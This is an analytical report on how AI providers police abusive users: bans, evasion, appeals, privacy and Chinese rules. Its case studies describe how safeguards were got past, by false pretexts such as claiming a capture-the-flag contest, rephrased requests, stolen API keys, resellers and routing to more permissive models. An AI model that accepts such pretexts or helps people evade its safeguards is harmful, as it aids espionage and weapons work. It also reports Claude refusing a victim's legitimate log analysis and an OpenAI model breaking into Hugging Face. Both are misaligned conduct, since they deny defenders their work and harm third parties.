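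Anthropic investigated two research programmes that used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Its biology filter let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent in such fields, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities.

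Credentials do not establish intent either. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at state-supported institutions, and Anthropic did not allege that they meant harm. An institutional affiliation can show that someone has a professional reason to ask, but a hostile government can supply that affiliation. The provider still has to monitor what approved users do.

The exclusion is a serious problem in security, where students, hobbyists and unpaid maintainers of open-source software may do useful work without an employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's route for individuals suits them better than a list of 200 organisations, if they have an accepted ID and can meet the security requirements. Anthropic has tried to share the benefits of Mythos without giving everyone direct access. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more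 defenders* that Claude Enterprise customers could have the model scan their code and suggest repairs, and that it would give $35 million in credits to open-source security work. These measures help people who need a flaw fixed, but do much less for independent researchers who need to work with the model directly.

Some attackers also try to steal access to restricted models. The group with the stockpiled accounts attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It never got access to the model, though it had already stolen API keys from one AI vendor. Vetting users is easiest to justify when a capability could do great damage and its legitimate users are few and easy to identify. It makes little sense for crime fiction, because crime writers have no credentials for a provider to check.

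### What abusers claimed, and how providers caught them

The attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

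The attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It did not say when the operation began. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Claude's errors also hindered them, because it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

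In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a user linked to China who got around a refusal by changing the pretext. Gemini had declined to help the user find weaknesses in a compromised system. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and got useful answers. The user went on to give the same excuse with other requests. Google disabled assets linked to the activity. Gemini was right to refuse at first, but if a refusal isn't recorded on the account, the user can keep trying excuses until one works.

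In another case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned with a request that looked less harmful, and had ChatGPT edit progress reports on such operations. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. From them, OpenAI also learned of a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account.

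People who use stolen credentials appear to be paying customers, so they do not need a pretext. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites. Its members used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, then altered the services' capabilities and sold access. Buyers made, among other things, nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

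Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued ten unnamed people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court order let the company seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

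A provider can use a lawsuit to pursue a person across accounts, which it cannot do with a ban. But lawsuits are slow, and a judgment may be hard to enforce abroad. Microsoft named the defendants seven months after it discovered the abuse. It presented the case as a powerful deterrent because suspected members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to its lawyers. Their reaction strongly suggests that the suit frightened them, but it is weak evidence that they stopped for good.

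In the spring of 2026, the French-speaking hacktivist mentioned earlier ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software mixed its requests with those of the keys' rightful owners, so a judgment about a whole account would have covered both the hacktivist and the owner. Before Anthropic disrupted the campaign, the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted. The stolen data included records of political donors and students, some of them minors, and the hacktivist built a website where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Since the owner of a stolen key has done nothing to deserve a ban, the provider can cancel the key and issue the owner a new one.

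The clearest example of ban evasion is a biology case from May 2026. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated because the application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available.

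Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results. Anthropic did not report that anyone had made a weapon or released a virus, so the case is stronger evidence of a failure to keep people out than of any resulting injury.

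A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and spreading the work over several sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation and banned the accounts after the test. By then, the group had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

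The providers chose which of these cases to publish, and they can publish only what they noticed. Even Anthropic's broader study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 covers only users it caught. Companies also have reasons to prefer cases that show their investigators succeeding, so the chikungunya case is more credible as evidence of weak enforcement because it reflects poorly on Anthropic. None of these disclosures can show what share of banned users return or how many abusers go unnoticed.

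### Beyond one provider's view

Resellers and cloud platforms can hide the user from the model's developer. For example, a person banned from ChatGPT could use the same models through a business that gets them from Microsoft's Azure, without OpenAI knowing who they are. An unauthorised reseller has a reason to hide its customers, and can spread one person's requests over many accounts or send several people's requests through one account.

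Another gap arises when the provider does not retain a customer's data. After the bans in the chikungunya case, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that access to sensitive biology requires some data retention as well as signals about the user's identity and institution.

Users can also take a refused request to a rival. The chikungunya platform automatically sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would probably refuse. Anthropic also observed employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable. They gave up because its safeguards degraded the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A provider that counted only attempts on its best-protected model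 would have recorded this as a success for its safeguards.

Some people use several services from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The dating-app network that Anthropic banned in 2026 used Claude to play the fictitious partners and other companies' models to suggest replies and make the pictures, so each provider would have seen only its own part of the fraud.

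When someone uses a downloadable model, there may be no provider monitoring how it is used. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

Providers try to close some of these gaps by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing batches of 50 political posts made to look spontaneous. Anthropic removed the account and found no evidence that the campaign had reached a real audience by then. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the other AI companies how the network had used their models.

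In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a more formal agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The published cases suggest that companies mostly share technical indicators, such as web domains, internet addresses and the names of fake social media accounts. A company that receives these can search its own records for the same operation, but they become less useful once the operator changes them.

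Sharing the identities of banned users would work better against people who move from one service to another. It would also make mistakes more damaging, because a novelist wrongly banned by one provider could lose access to the others. It is safer for a provider to treat another company's warning as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya, and to ban an account only on evidence from its own service.

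## Wrongful suspensions, appeals and privacy

A provider can ban the wrong person even when its evidence comes from its own service. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a user known online as log4j, who had been using its models to reverse-engineer a Samsung television (take its software apart to learn how it works). Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that OpenAI's stated reason was "cyber abuse".

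OpenAI banned a user two days after they published work on their own television, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The user lost about $500 in credit and denied having used OpenAI's models to write exploits. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The apology makes this an unusually clear false positive, but it followed loud public criticism, and a user with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

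### People whose work resembles abuse

Other people reported warnings and restrictions after using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine hardware or their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering and that the blocks were "mostly accidental", which he blamed on "difficult decision boundaries". The steps for removing advertisements from a television can look much like the early steps of an attack on someone else's device. Koebler found that some of these users were moving to models they could run themselves, where no provider monitors what they do.

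People who defend computer systems have the same difficulty. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude. According to 新智元, Claude's safeguards misclassified the analysis of attack logs as an attack, and Claude refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model running on its own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face was not suspended, but a provider that counted each refusal as a strike would have penalised the victim of the break-in.

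Documented cases mostly involve programmers and people doing creative work, but others can be mistaken for abusers for the same reason. A doctor may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a content moderator may paste in threats to have them translated. Both may do this every working day and, like the crime novelist described earlier, collect enough flags to resemble an abuser.

People who share an account can lose it because of what another user did. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collected complaints from people who had lost access to shared team accounts and, in some cases, to their saved chats. The complaints, which EconoTimes described as unverified, are weak evidence of wrongful bans, since sharing a login may itself break a provider's terms. But they show that people who keep their work in a chatbot can lose it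 when an account is closed.

### What users learn after a penalty

To contest a ban, a user needs to know which rule the provider applied and to what conduct. Gao and colleagues examined how much of this information American companies disclosed in late 2024 for 14 tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected 51 web pages of terms, usage policies and help articles, and at least two researchers coded each document.

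| What the published policies contain | Tools out of 14 |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting around the system's restrictions | 14 |
| A statement that users are ultimately liable for what they enter and generate | 12 |
| A description of automated detection | 7 |
| A description of human review | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal without legal action | 5 |
| Warnings to users whose prompts break the rules | 3 |

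The policies covered users' obligations much more thoroughly than their remedies. Most of the appeals applied only to account restrictions, so a user whose prompt was blocked by a filter usually could not appeal. One image generator, DreamStudio, advised users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt. Following that advice could lead to a ban on a service that counts blocked prompts towards one.

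In the second half of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for posts about moderation of creative work. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. Users of five of the six tools complained that filters blocked harmless requests. One user asked for a portrait and found that the word "headshot" was forbidden. Users of all six complained that the tools ignored context, for example by treating violence in a horror story as a real threat.

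Many of these users received only a generic notice that they had broken the rules. Some asked the chatbot why and got a nonsensical answer. A model usually has no record of why a separate filter intervened, so its explanation is a guess. One user objected to a hidden count of strikes towards a ban, and another had stopped using an image generator for fear of triggering more warnings.

Users of three tools described appeals that took a long time or never got a reply. One said recovering an OpenAI account had taken five months. People with a grievance are more likely to post, and the researchers could not check what the users had actually typed. The study is therefore good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but not of how often.

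According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, users can appeal by email or through its support service, and OpenAI reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. But OpenAI says only that it "may" give details and reasons and "may" reassess the case. European Union law gives some users firmer rights to reasons and a complaint. OpenAI also warns that it can act against users who misuse the complaints process, which may discourage frivolous appeals but could also worry honest users who have already lost an account.

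### Appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the most useful series of figures on appeals. The table compares its figures for the first half of 2026 with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
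| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is an error rate. If the provider never restores an abuser by accident, the share of bans it overturns equals the share that are mistakes, multiplied by the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and the share of their appeals that succeed. The provider overturned 0.37 per cent of bans in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with many different error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.37 per cent of bans would be mistakes. If only a fifth of them appealed and half of those won, the error rate would be 3.7 per cent, or about 420,000 accounts.

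The 10.6 per cent figure is just as hard to interpret, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Somebody who used a program to open thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal against each ban, while a person who has lost years of work has a strong reason to appeal. Some abusers will also appeal in case the provider reinstates them. To estimate e directly, a provider would have to re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those not appealed against.

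The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans roughly tripled in 2026. The company may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or reversed one large error that affected many accounts. It also bans accounts for breaking its terms or country rules, so many of the 42,000 overturned bans may have been unrelated to harmful requests.

Providers can also correct mistakes without an appeal. On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status messages. OpenAI restored access and emailed those affected. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes. Counts of successful appeals may leave out corrections like these.

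Some users said the fix had not restored their accounts. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked people who were still locked out to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quoted support staff as saying that they could not reopen a final decision, even if it came before the wider fix. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI's appeals process could not correct a final decision even after the company discovered that its original evidence was faulty.

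OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it files warnings under the heading for suspensions and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. A rate calculated by dividing successful complaints by "suspensions" would therefore include many people who had never lost access.

### Protection for people who test safeguards

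Independent researchers who look for jailbreaks may break a provider's rules, since all 14 tools in the study by Gao and colleagues forbade users to get around their restrictions. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called on AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. They argued that fear of lawsuits or suspensions discourages useful research. They considered companies' own access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because each company chooses who may examine it.

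Attackers also claim to be researchers, as the 2025 espionage group did. If a provider exempted everyone who made this claim, abusers could always avoid enforcement by making it.

This objection is strong against accepting claims made in a prompt, but much weaker against checking them elsewhere. A university or another independent body could confirm a researcher's identity and project before testing starts, and the provider could then exempt a named account for a limited time. Researchers without an institution would still need another route, such as a quick appeal to somebody outside the enforcement team. While the appeal was pending, the provider could suspend the account if the tests had produced something dangerous.

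Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted narrower protections for people who join their vetting schemes, or Anthropic's HackerOne programme, and follow the terms. Outside these programmes, Anthropic's policy still forbids jailbreaking without its permission, so a researcher who jailbreaks a model first and reports it later depends on the company's goodwill.

Even a generous safe harbour for AI research might not have helped the owner of the Samsung television, who was studying the television rather than testing a model. Users like this need a more accurate filter, or a reviewer who reads the conversation before the provider bans them.

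### What providers keep and who reads it

A reviewer can read the conversation only if the provider has kept it. OpenAI's default limit for API logs is 30 days. Under its 2025 privacy guidance for consumers, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore still hold a score after deleting the conversation, and a reviewer might then be unable to check the score if the user disputed it.

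Most of the monitoring is automatic. Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Staff may then read what these tools flag. Access controls like Microsoft's limit casual snooping, but users may not know that a stranger has read their prompts.

Governments can also ask for stored data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data for 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It received another 224 requests for other account data and disclosed some in 146 cases. In the first half of 2026, requests rose to 146 for content and 620 for other data, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are very small for a service of ChatGPT's size, and some of the requests surely concerned serious crimes, but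 the disclosures show that logs kept for safety can be used for other purposes.

The argument for monitoring is that some abuse is visible only across several conversations. Anthropic found the spam network and the espionage campaign from patterns of activity. A provider that kept no history might have to make its filters stricter for everyone. Records can also protect users accused of abuse. If OpenAI had deleted the television owner's conversations, its staff would have found it harder to establish that the ban was a mistake.

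Nearly everyone whose conversations a provider scans has done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and some will say less if they expect a stranger to read their messages. Stored conversations can also leak. A provider may start enforcing minor rules with a system built to catch weapon-makers, because adding a category takes little extra work. Users have few ways to notice such a change, since providers rarely publish their thresholds.

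The case for storing chats is strongest for flagged exchanges about severe harms and weakest for years of ordinary conversation. A provider could delete unflagged text quickly but keep the evidence behind a ban until the time for an appeal has passed. A 30-day limit would be too short for that evidence if appeals took five months.

Business customers who opt out of data retention get more privacy, but staff can do less to check for mistakes. Microsoft's staff do not review exempted customers' prompts. OpenAI's staff see only the type of risk, so they cannot tell whether the system has wrongly flagged fiction as a real plan to cause harm. The customer would have to supply the missing context.

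Abusers can exploit the same arrangement, as users of the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic's scheme for keeping logs in the customer's own cloud storage is a reasonable compromise for large companies, but it does not give individual subscribers the same control.

### How a court tests automated penalties

The Beijing Internet Court, which hears disputes about online services, has dealt with many users' challenges to automated penalties. The cases below concern content and shopping platforms, not chatbots. 费 (2026), in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章*, reported that the court's cases about platforms' penalties rose from 311 in 2024 to 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026.

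In one case, a platform's algorithm flagged a user named Tang for posting AI-generated text without labelling it. The platform hid the text and barred Tang from posting. When Tang sued, the platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret it did not have to explain. The court accepted that platforms may check for AI-generated text, but held that they need a reasonable basis for a penalty. Tang had written the text spontaneously, so it was unrealistic to demand earlier drafts as proof. Only the platform knew how the algorithm had reached its result, and the platform had explained too little. The court ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from its records.

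A platform with better evidence won a case about a much heavier penalty, a permanent ban from a short-video service. It had banned a user named Zheng for excessive attention to content about children. Zheng argued that the service itself had recommended the videos. However, the court's own summary, 北京互联网法院's *案例丨网络服务提供者有权基于算法对侵害未成年人权益行为采取账号封禁等管理措施* (2026), describes many suggestive comments that Zheng had left under videos involving children. The platform had penalised the account three times before, and a person had checked the algorithm's finding. The court held that the ban did not go further than necessary.

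The court also asks whether a penalty fits the conduct and the user's record, and whether the platform began with milder measures. It upheld a permanent ban on product promotion for a livestreamer named Li, who, despite several warnings and penalties, had kept claiming that ordinary foods could treat autism and ringing in the ears. Temporary measures also have limits. The owner of an online shop won the release of money that a platform had frozen over two suspicious orders. The freeze was reasonable at first, but the platform had kept it in place without verifying the transactions or saying when it would end.

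A chatbot provider could apply the same tests by keeping the exchanges that led to a ban, having a person check them and telling the user what conduct broke the rule. A notice that cited only "cyber abuse" would not tell the user which conduct was at fault. The comparison is limited because Zheng's comments were public, while a chatbot request may reach nobody else. Providers also have a stronger reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a filter works can help people evade it. But the court faulted Tang's platform for not reasonably explaining its decision, and a provider can often give such an explanation without publishing its algorithm.

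The court was less sympathetic to a user named Zhang, who had lent an account to somebody who used it to post sexual material that directed viewers elsewhere. The platform permanently barred the account from posting, and Zhang sued, arguing that another person was responsible. The court dismissed the claim because Zhang had registered the account under a verified identity, had a duty to keep it secure and should have foreseen the risk of lending it. This reasoning covers a voluntary loan and would be much harder to apply to the owner of a stolen API key.

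## China's duty to act against users who induce illegal output

China legally requires providers of generative AI to act against some users. The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. They exclude research and internal use.

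Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers both illegal content and illegal use of a service, according to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly deal with it, for example by stopping its generation and transmission and removing it. The provider must also correct the fault, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must act under the law and its agreement with the user, with measures that include warning the user, limiting functions, and suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

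Neither branch of Article 14 clearly covers sustained manipulation. A user who tries twenty times and fails has produced no illegal content, and asking a chatbot for something forbidden may not itself be an illegal activity. The article also doesn't specify how many attempts a provider should tolerate or how long a suspension should last.

Its duty to keep records is also in tension with Article 11, which forbids providers from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user. A provider can satisfy both articles by keeping evidence of illegal use and deleting other conversations once it has no lawful reason to keep them. But it has to decide what counts as illegal use, and neither article sets a retention period.

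### From fixed counts to the provider's own threshold

A technical document issued in February 2024 gave providers a number. Its authors were National Technical Committee 260, the body that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, and its reference number is TC260-003. As translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), it tells providers to check what users type with keywords, classifiers and other means. A provider must take measures such as suspending the service if a user does any of the following:

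- enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row
- enters it five times in one day
- is obviously inducing the model to generate it

China's rules on online content define "illegal and unhealthy information" as 11 types of illegal content and 9 types of unhealthy content. The document focuses on 29 safety risks, ranging from inciting the overthrow of the state to breaching privacy.

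This is a strike rule that counts inputs, so a refused request counts as much as a successful one. Tracking the daily total requires simple account-level monitoring, but the count resets each day. A user who sent four forbidden requests a day, never three in a row, could send 1,460 a year without reaching either limit. Only the clause on obvious inducement would apply to this user, and applying it requires judgement.

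The rule also applies regardless of an input's purpose. On a literal reading, the provider should act against a content moderator who uses the chatbot to translate five threats in one day.

In April 2025, China issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, and it took effect on 1 November. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Section 6.5 of the standard still requires providers to detect what users enter, but it replaces "three" and "five" with "many times" and "a certain number of times". Each provider chooses its own figures and must announce its rules to users.

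| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated forbidden inputs | Three in a row | "Many times" in succession |
| Total in one day | Five | A number the provider sets |
| Obvious inducement | Refuse to answer and act against the user | Refuse to answer |
| Duty to announce the rule to users | None specified | Yes |
| Length of suspension | Not specified | Not specified |
| Attacks to watch for in model inputs | Flooding the service with traffic, planting malicious scripts, injection | Injection, data theft, adversarial attacks |

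TC260-003 treated obvious inducement as a ground both for suspending the user and for refusing the request. The new standard keeps only the duty to refuse, in section 5.2. A provider can therefore meet section 6.5 without suspending a user for a single obvious attempt, although Article 14 of the Measures may still require action if the attempt is part of an illegal activity.

The change gives providers useful freedom to set their own limits. A service for novelists can tolerate more flags than a homework helper for children, and a provider can adjust its limit as its filters improve. Honest users also learn that a limit exists. But the standard sets no minimum or maximum, so a provider could announce a limit of 3 or 300. It also doesn't clearly require the provider to publish the figure, so a notice that repeated violations may lead to suspension might be enough.

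The last row of the table reflects a change in the threats that concern the drafters. The 2024 list of "malicious input attacks" came mostly from ordinary website security. Section 5.3 of the new standard requires providers to monitor model inputs continuously for attacks, including adversarial ones. That term is broad enough to cover many jailbreaks. The monitoring requirement is separate from the rule on suspending users, so a provider could detect an attack under section 5.3 without counting it against the account.

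The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device. The service must start through official channels, check generated content with tools such as keyword lists, and keep safety logs that can be uploaded when the device is online or exported locally. These logs would give a provider some evidence of repeated attempts that it would otherwise never see, but only if the user runs the official software.

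### How an assessor checks compliance

An assessor checks compliance with the rule on suspensions mostly by reading documents. Under Appendix B.2.3.5 of the standard, the assessor confirms that the provider has a mechanism for detecting forbidden inputs and has published rules for dealing with them. The assessor also checks that the provider employs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, looks for records of improvements that came from their work, and interviews them about their duties. The provider has to satisfy every item.

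That procedure does not require the assessor to open an account, send forbidden requests and check whether a suspension follows. The assessor also does not examine a sample of suspended accounts for mistakes. A provider with a clear policy and well-prepared staff could therefore pass even if its counter for forbidden requests did not work.

The standard tests the model itself much more directly. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks: the 29 mentioned above and two for specialised services such as medical advice. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions for people to judge and another 1,000 for automated checks. In each set, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

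The test uses questions that deliberately probe for risky output and checks the model's raw answers, before any output filter, so the remaining 10 per cent does not mean that one in ten answers on a Chinese chatbot can be illegal. The rule on users still matters because repeated attempts make success more likely. If each attempt at forbidden output had a 10 per cent chance of success, a user would have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts and 41 per cent within five. A provider that relied on the model alone would have to act against users very early.

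The standard has a separate test for refusals, with at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The standard sets no similar limit on how often a provider wrongly suspends users. Its general complaint rules require a way to complain and a deadline for handling complaints. A suspended user can also go to court, where judges have asked platforms to justify automated penalties.

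The GB/T prefix marks the new standard as recommended, so a provider does not break the law merely by departing from it. Its practical force comes from Article 17 of the Measures, which requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under TC260-003, providers were to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed and submit the report. According to its introduction, the new standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has a strong reason to comply with it.

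That pressure may weaken once the service is running. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Several of these companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement may have made the rules more workable and may partly explain why the fixed counts disappeared, although the standard gives no reason for the change.

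### Companion chatbots

China added rules for companion chatbots on 15 July 2026, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services took effect (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

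The new measures aim mainly to protect users from the chatbot. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

Article 8 also bars companion services from spreading obscene or pornographic material or inciting crime. This applies even when a user has made repeated efforts to obtain the material. The 2023 Measures remain the clearest authority for sanctions against the user, since they also cover companion chatbots, which generate text for the public. If a user uses one for illegal activities, the provider must choose from the same range of penalties, from a warning to ending the service, and must keep records and report.

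It can be hard to tell which company has to act when a companion app runs on another company's model. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the new measures for leaving the regulated parties' position unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This would help with persistent users in particular, because the app could suspend them and the model's developer could fix the weakness they exploited.

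How closely a provider should watch its users is also unsettled. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance said that providers inevitably have to pay attention to users' condition and intervene. Xin said the authorities would have to keep working out in practice how to balance protection with users' autonomy. Conversations with a companion chatbot are often more intimate than other chats, so reading them to find offenders intrudes more on innocent users' privacy.

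Some large companies withdrew their products instead. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the July rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their companion apps. One woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Closing a service prevents misuse of it, but also takes it away from users who never asked for anything illegal.

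### The Alien Chat case

A provider that lets users obtain illegal output can face criminal charges, as the developers of the companion app Alien Chat did. They began work in May 2023 and put the app on sale in June. They connected it to language models from outside China without a security assessment or registration. Users could create characters or talk to those that others had made. The app promoted popular characters through rankings and rewarded their creators.

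Police arrested two developers in April 2024 after a user complained, when the Interim Measures had been in force for eight months. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid some 3.63 million yuan in total (roughly $500,000).

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. One developer received four years in prison and the other received 18 months. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that much of the evidence came from a random sample of 150 paying users. Examiners classed 3,618 of the sample's 12,495 chat segments (29 per cent) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users.

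The developers reviewed only the background descriptions of characters. The court found that they had not substantively reviewed what users typed or what the model answered, which violated the Interim Measures. A character with a harmless description could therefore pass review and then take part in any conversation.

The 141 users averaged about 26 obscene segments each, so account-level monitoring with a strict limit on repeat offenders could have driven away a large share of the app's paying customers. This conflict of interest is much weaker for providers of general-purpose chatbots, because most of their customers pay for something other than obscene content.

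### Whether users or system prompts caused the content

The main dispute was over who caused the obscene output. The developers had written system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. According to the court, these prompts allowed the model to produce explicit sexual content and to disregard morality, ethics and law. The court concluded that the developers had trained the AI to produce obscene material and played a decisive part in creating it. It also relied on the Interim Measures, which hold providers responsible as content producers.

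The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and more emotional. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* reports that Zhou Xiaoyang, the lawyer for one of the developers, said foreign models at the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway. Users had testified that they steered conversations toward sex. Zhou also argued that the chats were private and had done little harm to society.

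Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned the conviction on a different ground. Yan argued that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography, and doubted that they should go to prison for this if the users themselves had committed no offence.

The sample does not establish whether the system prompts or the users' messages caused the obscene output. Since 71 per cent of the segments were not obscene, the system prompts did not make such output inevitable. But 94 per cent of the sampled users received some, which is hard to attribute to a few determined manipulators. The sample also covered only paying users, who may have wanted sexual content more than other users did. A better test would give the same user messages to the same model with and without the developers' prompts, and compare the replies. Zhou asked for experiments on whether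 identical prompts would always lead to pornographic content. Such experiments could show how much the users' messages mattered, but the prompts could still be an important cause even if the results varied.

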